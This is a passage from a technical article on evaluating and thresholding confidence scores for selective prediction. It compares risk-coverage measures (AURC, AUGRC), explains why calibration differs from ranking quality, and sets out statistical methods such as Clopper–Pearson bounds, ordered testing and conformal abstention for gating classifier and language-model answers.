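where $R(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$. On the ten answers, joining the points with straight lines from zero coverage gives 0.13. The closed formula gives the same, $\tfrac{5}{24}\times0.24+0.08=0.13$. AUGRC is a probability: if we pick one answer at random and use the score of another random answer as the threshold, it is the chance that the first answer is both wrong and released. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a random score gives half the error rate on average.

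### How much one confident error should count

The two areas differ in the weight they give to an error at each position. An error at rank $j$ enters the selective risk at rank $j$ and at every later rank, always divided by the number of answers released so far. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, write out its total contribution to AURC, along with the weights for an area calculated in the same way as AUGRC:

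$$\text{AURC: }\ \frac1n\left(\frac1j+\frac1{j+1}+\dots+\frac1n\right),\qquad \text{AUGRC: }\ \frac{n-j+\frac12}{n^2}.$$

In a test set of 10,000 answers, moving an error from rank 100 to rank 1 more than doubles its contribution to AURC but raises its contribution to AUGRC by only 1%. The next table shows the effect of this difference on variants of the ten answers.

| Variant | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
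|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.79 | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Answer 8 is wrong | 50% | 0.88 | 0.256 | 0.078 | 0.155 |
| Answer 7 moves up two places | 60% | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.150 |
| Answer 3 moves up two places, to the top | 60% | 0.71 | 0.372 | 0.259 | 0.150 |
| Another model: 3 right, 4 wrong, 2 right, 1 wrong | 50% | 0.68 | 0.317 | 0.139 | 0.205 |

Moving answer 7 or answer 3 up two places puts two more pairs in the wrong order, so both moves have the same effect on AUROC and the same effect on AUGRC. But AURC rises by 0.037 for answer 7 and by 0.150 for answer 3. The other model in the last row is less accurate than the variant with answer 3 at the top and has a lower AUROC, but its AURC is better. The row where answer 8 is wrong shows that excess AURC, like AUROC, can improve when the model gets worse.

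On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one system beat another on both accuracy and AUROC but had the worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, four very confident ones caused the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. Both systems made their most confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may magnify mistakes in the labels. The same could happen with generated text if a language model grades the answers and wrongly marks a few very confident ones as errors.

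They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, averaging the ranks over 500 random resamplings of each test set. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Some of these changes may come from tuning, because the researchers chose certain training settings separately for each measure. On the BREEDS dataset, one score came seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC, but when they used the settings chosen with AUGRC for both measures, it came first by AURC and second by AUGRC. However, *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which compares gates for models that match images with text, reached the same conclusions with both measures.

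### Reasons to keep AURC, or to use one point

A difference in rankings between two measures doesn't show which measure is right. The criticism that AURC can get worse as ranking improves also assumes that AUROC defines a better ranking. AURC always falls when a wrong answer changes places with a right answer below it. It gives more weight to such swaps near the top, which some operators would want. In the last two rows of the table, the less accurate model makes no errors among its three most confident answers, whereas the variant with answer 3 at the top begins with an error. The model with the lower AURC is the better choice for a gate that releases at most 30% of answers, but the worse one at 50% coverage and above.

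Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when the target coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This assumption is reasonable for researchers who do not know where others will use their score. AUGRC multiplies each selective risk by its coverage, so a given selective risk counts nine times as much at 90% coverage as at 10%. This suits systems that must answer most questions, but it gives little weight to errors among the safest tenth of answers, which may be the only ones a cautious operator wants to release.

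An operator who knows the required coverage or risk does not need the area under the curve. When two curves cross, each system is better over part of the range, and the area does not show where. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a gate can have a better area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet be worse at 80%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on checking scientific claims, therefore reports the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC. An operator can also fix the risk and compare coverages. At 2% error, one ImageNet classifier in Cattelan and Silva's comparison could cover 61.9% of the images and another only 36.2%.

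The choice of measure also affects studies of language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested a change to a score for models that call software functions. Normalised AURC improved on seven of ten test splits, was unchanged on two and worsened slightly on one. AUROC changed only slightly, rising on some splits and falling on others. Judged by AUROC alone, the change could have seemed to make little difference.

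### How many labelled answers the curve needs

An AURC from a test set is an estimate of the value for all inputs. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that this underlying value is a weighted error rate,

$$\text{AURC}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\!\big(1-G(x)\big)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $G(x)$ is the share of inputs with a score no higher than that of $x$. The weights average 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6, and there is no upper limit. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few very confident answers, whose exact position in the full population is the hardest to determine.

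Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual estimate converges to the true value and that its error shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. At that rate, going from 100 to 10,000 labelled answers reduces the error about sevenfold. The weights are biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Zhou and colleagues also split test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared each batch's estimate with the value for the whole test set. The usual estimate approached that value as the batches grew. Franc and colleagues had proposed a substitute that is easier to optimise, but it did not reliably approach the value.

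A confidence interval shows the remaining uncertainty in the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Operadic consistency* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in language models, calculates this interval with the bootstrap. It redraws the test questions at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the area each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Comparing two scores can require many labels, even if both belong to the same model. If two systems give identical answers, their accuracies are equal whatever the labels are. Comparing their AUGRC, however, requires knowing which answers are wrong, because the two scores rank the answers differently. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, measured how many labels it takes to be certain which score would have the better AUGRC if the whole test set were labelled. In ten comparisons with image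 classifiers, the procedure used 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC reduced this to 50% to 67%. Both ranges apply to one fixed test set and don't account for the further uncertainty about new inputs.

### From the curve to a working gate

A standard risk-coverage curve counts every error equally. Lei and colleagues proved that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers have the same AURC and excess AURC, even if one errs on medicine doses and the other on practice algebra. Their own measure weights each error by its estimated seriousness, which language models judged by comparing questions four at a time. These judgements correlated at 0.71 with human rankings. In a test of 20 language models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini scored higher, 0.82 to 0.73. Much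 of its advantage came from refusing 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test recorded only whether each model answered or refused, so it gives little evidence of how well a finer confidence score would rank the answers.

An operator also cannot draw the curve for today's questions until someone has checked the answers. A curve drawn from last month's labelled questions applies to today's only if the mix of questions and the model's accuracy on them have stayed the same. In the earlier example, AURC rises from 0.222 to 0.378 when questions like number 3 become three times as common.

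Even without shift, the curve does not give the operator a threshold, because neither axis shows the scores. On the ten answers, any threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.70 releases the same six answers, so thresholds of 0.61 and 0.70 share a point on the curve. If many of tomorrow's answers score 0.65, a threshold of 0.61 will release them all, while 0.70 will withhold them all. A score can therefore rank answers well and still lead to thresholds that miss the target risk, so *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports a second measure beside excess AURC. It sets a threshold for each of a range of target risks and averages the gap between the target and the selective risk on the test data.

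## Why a calibrated score can still be a poor gate

Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to rank answers well. Suppose we give each of the ten answers a score of 0.60, the model's average accuracy. This score is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers scored 0.60 are right. But it is useless for gating, because any threshold up to 0.60 releases all ten answers and any higher threshold releases none.

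Researchers usually measure miscalibration by *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort the outputs into bins by score, take the difference between accuracy and average score in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{average score}_b\big| .$$

The table compares four scores for the ten answers, using one bin for scores above 0.75 and one for the rest. AUROC counts a tied pair as half.

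| Score | ECE | AUROC | Highest coverage with at most 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.097 | 0.79 | 60% |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.80 for the top five, 0.40 for the bottom five | 0 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Right answers first, scored 0.10, 0.09, … down to 0.01 | 0.545 | 1.00 | 70% |

The score with the worst calibration makes the best gate here, and both perfectly calibrated scores make worse gates than the original.

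### What rescaling can change

Many calibration methods take a finished score and pass it through a function $\phi$ that corrects its values. If $\phi$ is strictly increasing, a higher score always stays higher, so

$$s(x)\ge\theta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \phi(s(x))\ge\phi(\theta).$$

A gate that compares $\phi(s)$ with $\phi(\theta)$ therefore releases exactly the same outputs as one that compares $s$ with $\theta$. As the threshold moves from the top of its scale to the bottom, both gates release outputs in the same order, with the same coverage and selective risk at each step. The risk-coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC and AUROC do not change.

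Binning is not strictly increasing, because it replaces every score in a range with the accuracy observed in that range, which creates ties. In the third row of the table, answer 6 has the same score as the four answers below it, three of which are wrong. The gate can no longer release answer 6 without the other four, so its coverage at a 20% limit falls from 60% to 50%. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function to the checked answers, does less damage. It would give the ten answers four values: 1 for the top two, 0.75 for the next four, 0.50 for the next two and 0 for the last two. The gate could then still stop after six answers.

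*Temperature scaling*, the most widely used of these methods, is a less obvious case. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number $T$, fitted on labelled data. If $d_j$ is the distance between the top logit and the logit of another class $j$, the largest class probability becomes

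$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}} .$$

With two classes, the score depends only on the gap between their logits and rises with that gap at every temperature, so changing the temperature cannot reorder the inputs. With three or more classes, the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which the other two classes' logits are both 1 below the top class on one input, and 0.1 and 3 below it on another. At $T=1$ the scores are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. Raising the temperature increases the trailing classes' combined share of the probability. The first input's score falls further because both of its trailing classes gain substantially relative to the top class, while the closer one on the second input was already almost level with it.

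Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't quite follow, since the two inputs in their example have equal scores at about $T=1.7$ and stay swapped at every higher temperature. Their experiments are better evidence than this argument that temperature scaling changes little.

### Five sources of the gap to the ideal curve

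The *selective classification gap* at coverage $c$ is the accuracy on the ideal curve minus the accuracy of the outputs the gate releases. Integrating this gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC. Rabanser and Papernot proved that five terms together bound the gap.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model is correct on input $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the highest probability of being correct that any predictor could have on that input. Let $A_c$ be the set of inputs for which the gate releases the model's output, and let $A_c^*$ be an equally large set of the inputs with the highest $p(x)$.

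| Term | Definition | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | average of $1-m(x)$ over $A_c$ | nothing, for the given inputs; cleaner labels remove the part due to labelling mistakes |
| Model limits | average of $m(x)-p(x)$ over $A_c$ | a more capable model |
| Ranking error | average of $p$ over $A_c^*$ minus average of $p$ over $A_c$ | a score with a better order |
| Sampling error | $C\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ for $n$ test examples, a constant $C$ and a failure probability $\delta$ | more labelled examples |
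| Remainder | incomplete training, distribution shift, a badly placed threshold, ties | better training, adaptation to the new data, finer scores |

The definition of model limits here differs from the printed one, which compares $p(x)$ with the probability that the label is 1. Those two quantities are equal whenever the model predicts 1, even if the prediction is almost certainly wrong, and the bound can then fail.

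Suppose a model gets equal numbers of contract and tax questions. It is right on 90% of the contract questions, where the best possible predictor would be right on 95%. On the tax questions, the model is right 60% of the time and the best possible predictor would be right 90% of the time. A bad score ranks the tax questions first, so at 50% coverage the gate answers only those. The noise is 0.10, which is the best predictor's error rate on tax questions. The model limits are 0.30, the difference between the best predictor's accuracy and the model's on those questions. The ranking error is also 0.30, the difference between the model's accuracy on contract questions and on tax questions. The model's overall accuracy is 75%, so the ideal curve has no errors at 50% coverage. The gate is wrong on 40% of the questions it answers, so the gap is 0.40.

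The three terms add up to 0.70, well above the actual gap, because the model's weakness on tax questions counts twice: once as a model limit and once as a ranking error. In fact, noise and model limits always add up to the selective risk, and the gap can never exceed the selective risk. The five terms are therefore useful as a list of things to check, but they do not divide the gap into shares. An exact division has only two parts:

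$$\text{gap}=\big(\text{ideal accuracy}-\text{average of }p\text{ over }A_c^*\big)+\text{ranking error}.$$

In the example, the two parts are 0.10 and 0.30. With a perfect ranking, the gate would have released the answers to the contract questions and removed the 0.30. The 0.10 would remain, because no score based on the questions can predict which tenth of those answers will be wrong.

### Better calibration, same gap

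To test the effect of calibration, Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared four scores:

- the largest class probability;
- the same probability after temperature scaling;
- a score from self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of doubtful images during training;
- a score from an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks.

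Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes this work, reports the following results. Each cell gives the excess AURC and then the ECE; lower is better for both.

| Score | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
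| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble had more than twice the calibration error of the temperature-scaled score, but its gap was about a quarter smaller. Self-adaptive training barely improved the small network's calibration but reduced the gap more than temperature scaling did.

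Better ranking may not account for the whole improvement, because an ensemble and a retrained network also give different answers from the original model, and excess AURC depends partly on accuracy, as the ten-answer variants showed. The comparison between the first two rows avoids this problem because temperature scaling never changes which class comes first.

The table also shows that moving from the small network to the larger ResNet-18 reduced the gap more than any change of score did. To study noise, the researchers used versions of the CIFAR datasets with labels from several people, and separated the images on which people disagreed most. The accuracy-coverage curve was lower on these images.

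Rabanser's thesis lists vector scaling, which adjusts the logits class by class, among the ways to improve a ranking. But because vector scaling can reorder outputs, it can also make the ranking worse. The conference paper by Rabanser and Papernot advises against it for selective prediction, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both vector scaling and binning consistently lowered AUROC.

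### The same test on damaged images and another hospital

Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap under distribution shift. They used CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and compression, to CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. The excess AURC rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity, according to Rabanser's thesis. The gap also widened on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images.

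They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs under shift. The results are consistent with this, but a wider gap does not prove it, because damaged images also make the model less accurate. For a score that orders outputs at random, the excess AURC is about $-a\ln a$ for accuracy $a$, which is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%. The gap can therefore grow several times larger without any loss of ranking quality. Normalised AURC would have helped to separate worse ranking from lower accuracy. The tests also redraw the whole curve on the new images, so they do not show what happens when an operator keeps an old threshold.

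### First tests on language models

An appendix to the paper applies the same analysis to two sizes of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (many subjects). The score was the probability of the answer's first token.

| Model | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge excess AURC | MMLU accuracy | MMLU excess AURC |
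|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 59.6% | 0.107 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 74.5% | 0.082 |

The larger model had the smaller gap on both tests. Rabanser and Papernot report that, on the smaller model, temperature scaling lowered ECE without reducing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies lowered both.

They also split the MMLU questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller model, the excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random order gives at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so the score was almost useless on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this to irreducible noise. However, people and language models may also disagree because the models are wrong about a question with a clear answer, so the split probably mixes noise with model limits.

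These experiments are small, and choosing one of a few options is much simpler than writing free text, but they suggest that the distinction between calibration and ranking carries over to language models.

### When the numbers themselves matter

Calibration matters when the operator calculates the threshold from costs. With an error cost of 10 and an abstention cost of 2, Chow's rule releases answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.8. Suppose 1,000 queries fall into three groups, and the score ranks the groups correctly but is too high for all of them.

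| Queries | Score | True probability of being right | Average cost if released | Cost if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 5 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0.8 on the score, the gate releases the top two groups, for a total expected loss of 2,200. Withholding everything would give a lower loss of 2,000, even though the score ranks the groups perfectly. With true probabilities, the same threshold would release only the top group, for a loss of 1,600.

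An increasing rescaling of the scores corrects a misplaced threshold. If calibration lowers a score of 0.85 to 0.65, a threshold of 0.8 is in the right place. Raising the threshold to 0.90 on the uncalibrated scores would have the same effect.

### A separate threshold for each class

A single rescaling is not enough when the errors in the probabilities differ between classes. Suppose a system labels satellite images as forest or crops, and its probabilities are accurate for crops but 0.10 too high for forest. It labels one image "crops" with a probability of 0.82 and another "forest" with a probability of 0.88, which should be 0.78. With the same costs as before, the gate should release the crops label and withhold the forest label. No single threshold can do this because the forest label has the higher score, but separate thresholds of 0.80 for crops and 0.90 for forest can.

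Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed class-specific thresholds in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* to correct for errors in the estimated probabilities, which make Chow's single threshold suboptimal. They reported an advantage for these thresholds on remote-sensing images. Hu's thresholds differ for another reason, that some errors are more serious than others. If the probabilities were exact and all errors were equally serious, every class would need the same threshold.

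Setting a separate threshold for each class changes the order in which the gate releases outputs, so it can improve the risk-coverage curve as well as the position on it. It cannot correct errors that vary within a class. It also needs more labels, because a holdout set of 1,000 examples spread evenly over 100 classes has only ten per class, no more than in our table.

### Calibrated overall, wrong within groups

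The same problem can arise between groups that are not classes. Suppose a chatbot answers equal numbers of history and law questions, and every answer has a score of 0.80. It gets 95% of the history questions right and 65% of the law questions. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 0.15 too low for history and 0.15 too high for law. It also can't be used to rank history answers above law answers.

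*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated within many groups at once. The groups can depend on the input, the score or the model's internal representations. The more finely the groups divide the inputs, the closer the score must come to each input's own correctness probability, which a gate needs to rank outputs perfectly.

A practical way to look for violations is to train a second predictor to forecast whether the model will be wrong, and see if it does better than the model's own score. In the chatbot example, the score implies a 20% chance of error on every question. The average squared difference between this forecast and the outcome, counting an error as 1 and a right answer as 0, is 0.16. A predictor given the topic would forecast 5% for history and 35% for law, which lowers the average to 0.1375. The reduction, 0.0225,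 is the predictor's *advantage*.

Rabanser and Papernot adapt a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues (2025), which shows that such an advantage is possible exactly when the model violates multicalibration. The violation is at least half the largest advantage and at most the square root of the largest advantage among predictors in a slightly wider class. In the chatbot example, the violation is 0.15, the square root of 0.0225.

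The advantage also limits the ranking error. If $s$ is the score and the second predictor knows the true correctness probability $p$, its advantage over the score is $\text{Adv}=\mathbb{E}[(p-s)^2]$. The gate and a perfect ranking can disagree on at most a share $2c$ of all inputs: $c$ that the gate should have released and $c$ that it should have withheld. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

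$$\text{ranking error at coverage } c \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{Adv}}{c}} .$$

The version in the paper omits the division by $c$, which makes it too strong. Suppose a model is always right on 1% of questions and right half the time on the others, and every answer has a score of 0.505. The advantage is about 0.0025, so the paper's bound would be 0.07. But at 1% coverage, the answers selected by a perfect ranking would all be right, while those selected by this score would be right only 50.5% of the time, a ranking error of almost 0.5. A small advantage over all inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a small ranking error when an operator releases only the safest few answers.

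To try the test, Rabanser and Papernot set aside a fifth of the training images and trained a small network on them to predict the errors of a ResNet-18 classifier from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, the predictor gained almost no advantage over any of the four scores during training. On CIFAR-100, it gained a large advantage over the largest class probability, with or without temperature scaling, but almost none over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other three scores.

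These results measure the change in advantage since the first round of training, so a value near zero does not rule out an advantage that existed from the start. A small network may also miss patterns that a better predictor would find. A positive result is more useful, because if a predictor forecasts errors better than the current score does, an operator can use its forecasts as the new score.

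## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Of the ten answers, a threshold of 0.70 releases six, one of which is wrong. This selective risk of 17% is within a limit of 20%, but six answers are weak evidence about the next thousand. Even if the gate's true selective risk were 58%, six released answers would include at most one error in about one holdout set in twenty.

The threshold that did best on a holdout set tends to have been lucky there. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured this effect on models that choose among options described in text. In each of 190 evaluations, Brom repeatedly drew a holdout set, set a threshold to meet a promised accuracy, and checked whether the resulting gate met it. Thresholds chosen by observed accuracy alone missed the promised accuracy more often than permitted in 147 evaluations, while those from Learn then Test, a method that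 allows for chance, did so in none.

Such methods let the operator fix two numbers: a limit $r^*$ on selective risk and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. They return a threshold $\hat\theta$ with

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat\theta)>r^*\big)\le\delta,$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the true selective risk at threshold $\theta$. The probability refers to the random draw of the holdout set. With $\delta=0.05$, at most one holdout set in twenty leads to a gate that breaks the limit.

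### How many error-free answers are enough

Take one threshold, fixed in advance, and suppose it releases $n$ holdout answers, $e$ of them wrong. If the true selective risk is $R$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $R$. The upper bound $b$ is the risk at which $e$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

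$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It falls below the true risk for at most a share $\delta$ of holdout sets.

With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$, so $b=1-\delta^{1/n}$. At 95% confidence, 25 error-free answers give a bound of 0.113, which is above a 10% limit. The bound first drops below 0.10 at 29 answers. The minimum for a 10% limit rises to 46 answers with one error, 61 with two and 76 with three. A 5% limit requires 59 error-free answers, and a 1% limit requires 299. These counts include only released answers, so a gate with 20% coverage needs about 145 labelled queries to release 29.

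Some methods use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate. This bound is easier to compute but looser. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% takes 150 error-free answers rather than 29.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

The operator still has to find a threshold that passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv do this with a binary search over the $m$ holdout examples:

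1. Sort the examples by confidence, lowest first, and start with the whole list as the search range.
2. Set the number of steps to $k=\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$, which is 13 for 5,000 examples.
3. Use the score of the example in the middle of the range as the threshold.
4. Count the examples at or above this threshold and the errors among them.
5. Compute the exact binomial bound, with $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$.
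6. If the bound is below $r^*$, continue in the lower-scoring half of the range, to release more. Otherwise continue in the higher-scoring half.
7. After $k$ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

Step 5 divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among the 13 thresholds. If each bound is too low with probability at most $\delta/13$, the probability that any of them is too low is at most $\delta$. The operator must still read the returned bound, because the last threshold may have failed the test in step 6.

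With $\delta=0.001$, this search produced the gates described earlier, which covered 78.6% of CIFAR-10 at a 1% target and almost 60% of ImageNet at 2%. The ImageNet gate used ResNet-50; with the older VGG-16, coverage was 53.5%. All three gates met their targets on the test half.

The reported bounds are nevertheless lower than the formula gives. The CIFAR-10 gate released about 3,910 holdout images and got 31 wrong. A gate with a true risk of 1% would make 31 or fewer errors about 11% of the time, far too often for 99.9% confidence. With $\delta=0.001$ and 13 steps, the exact bound is about 1.5%. For the ResNet-50 gate, it is about 2.3%. The gates worked, but the holdout data support a somewhat weaker guarantee than the published one.

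In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out another problem with binary search. The search assumes that if one threshold fails, all lower ones fail too, but selective risk can fall as coverage rises, as it does on the ten answers. With a 20% risk limit on those answers, a search that tried 40% coverage first would move to lower coverage and miss the point at 60%. The proof for the search is also not fully rigorous, because it treats each threshold as fixed even though the results of earlier steps determine which comes next.

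### Trying many thresholds

Choosing the list of thresholds before looking at the labels avoids both problems, but the operator must still account for the number of tests. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true risk just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general form of this calculation. In practice, the tests share many of the same released answers, so the chance that at least one passes is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

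The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, allows each of the 20 thresholds a failure probability of $0.05/20$. This raises the minimum number of error-free answers needed for a 10% limit from 29 to 57.

Ordered testing avoids dividing $\delta$. The operator lists the thresholds from strictest to most lenient, tests each at the full $\delta$, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. The example below uses 300 labelled answers, a limit of 10% and $\delta=0.05$. A threshold passes if the probability in the last column is at most $\delta$, or equivalently, if its upper bound is at most the limit.

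| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Chance of so few errors if the true risk were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 1 | 0.034 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 0.024 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 8 | 0.031 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 17 | 0.29 |

In ordered testing, three thresholds pass before 0.80 fails, so the system uses 0.85, which gives 50% coverage. Bonferroni's correction compares each probability with $0.05/4=0.0125$, so no threshold passes and the system withholds every answer.

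The full $\delta$ is allowed because the procedure can return an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true risk exceeds the limit, only if it gets past the first such threshold on the list. That happens with probability at most $\delta$, no matter which thresholds come later. The argument doesn't require selective risk to rise steadily with coverage.

However, testing can end too early if the first threshold releases too few answers. If the list above began with a threshold that released 20 answers, even a perfect record would have a probability of 0.12, and testing would stop at once. *Learn then Test* (2021) therefore allows several starting points, which share $\delta$ equally, and *I-CALM* (2026) uses this version for language-model answers. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies ordered testing to question answering and requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. If no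 scores are tied, this requirement can never be met literally, because the strictest threshold releases a single answer and, even if that answer is right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.95. In practice, testing has to begin at a looser threshold. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, *COIN* kept 85% of the right answers from the language model Qwen2.5-14B at an error limit of 15%, which was 36 percentage points more than an earlier method, conformal alignment.

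### Conformal abstention

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced *conformal risk control*, which limits the average of any bounded loss that never rises as a system becomes more cautious. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used it to decide when a language model should abstain. Their loss is 1 if the system releases a wrong answer, and 0 if it releases a right answer or abstains. Raising the threshold can turn a wrong release into an abstention but never the reverse, so this loss meets the condition.

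Let $W(\theta)$ be the number of the $n$ holdout queries on which a gate with threshold $\theta$ releases a wrong answer. The rule takes the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{W(\theta)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha ,$$

and the probability that the next query receives a wrong answer is then at most $\alpha$.

The added 1 counts the new query, which nobody has checked, as an error. Suppose someone had checked it and picked the lowest threshold at which at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ queries get a wrong answer. Each of the $n+1$ queries is equally likely to be the new one, so the new one would get a wrong answer with probability at most $\alpha$. The actual rule counts the new query as an error whether or not it is one, so its threshold is at least as high as this hypothetical one, and a higher threshold cannot increase the loss.

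On the ten answers, $\alpha=0.20$ allows one wrong release, since $2/11$ is about 0.18, and the gate releases the top six answers. Setting $\alpha=0.10$ allows none, so the gate releases only the top two. If $\alpha$ is below $1/11$, the gate withholds everything. To release anything at a limit of 5%, the gate needs at least 19 holdout queries.

This guarantee is weaker than the binomial one because it averages over holdout sets as well as queries. One operator's holdout set may well produce a gate that releases wrong answers on more than a share $\alpha$ of queries. Markov's inequality can convert the average into a bound for a single gate, but a 5% average guarantees only that, with 90% confidence, the gate releases wrong answers on at most 50% of queries. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also test versions with a high-probability guarantee, which need a larger safety margin.

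In their experiments, Gemini Pro answered each question once and then ten more times with more randomness. The confidence score was the same model's estimate of how many of the ten answers agreed with the original. On puzzles about when a person could have visited some place, with 3,200 holdout questions and $\alpha=0.10$, the gate released wrong answers to 8.2% of test questions and withheld answers to 11.7%.

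### Wrong per query, or wrong per released answer

Conformal abstention counts errors as a share of all queries, as Chow did. Dividing the 8.2% error rate by the 88.3% coverage gives a selective risk of 9.3%. The two rates are close because the gate let most answers through.

A system that answers half its queries and releases a wrong answer on 5% of all queries has a selective risk of 10%, meaning that 10% of its released answers are wrong. With the same 5% error rate over all queries, a quarter of the released answers are wrong at 20% coverage, and all of them could be wrong at 5% coverage. All three cases satisfy a conformal abstention guarantee that limits released wrong answers to 5% of all queries. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also distinguish this guarantee from a limit on selective risk when they describe the method.

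A limit per query suits an operator who has to plan for the total number of mistakes, such as complaints per thousand customers. A user deciding how far to trust a released answer needs a limit on selective risk. The limit per query implies a useful limit on selective risk only if coverage has a guaranteed minimum. For example, a 5% limit per query and coverage of at least 50% imply a selective risk of at most 10%.

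The same confusion occurs with conformal prediction, an older method that returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set misses the true label at most some fixed share of the time, such as 5%. With two classes, a system can release a label when the set contains just one and abstain otherwise. A set with both labels always contains the true label, so all the errors fall on the other sets. If half the sets contain both labels and half contain one, up to 10% of the released labels are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the correct rate and show that several earlier papers used wrong formulas for it.

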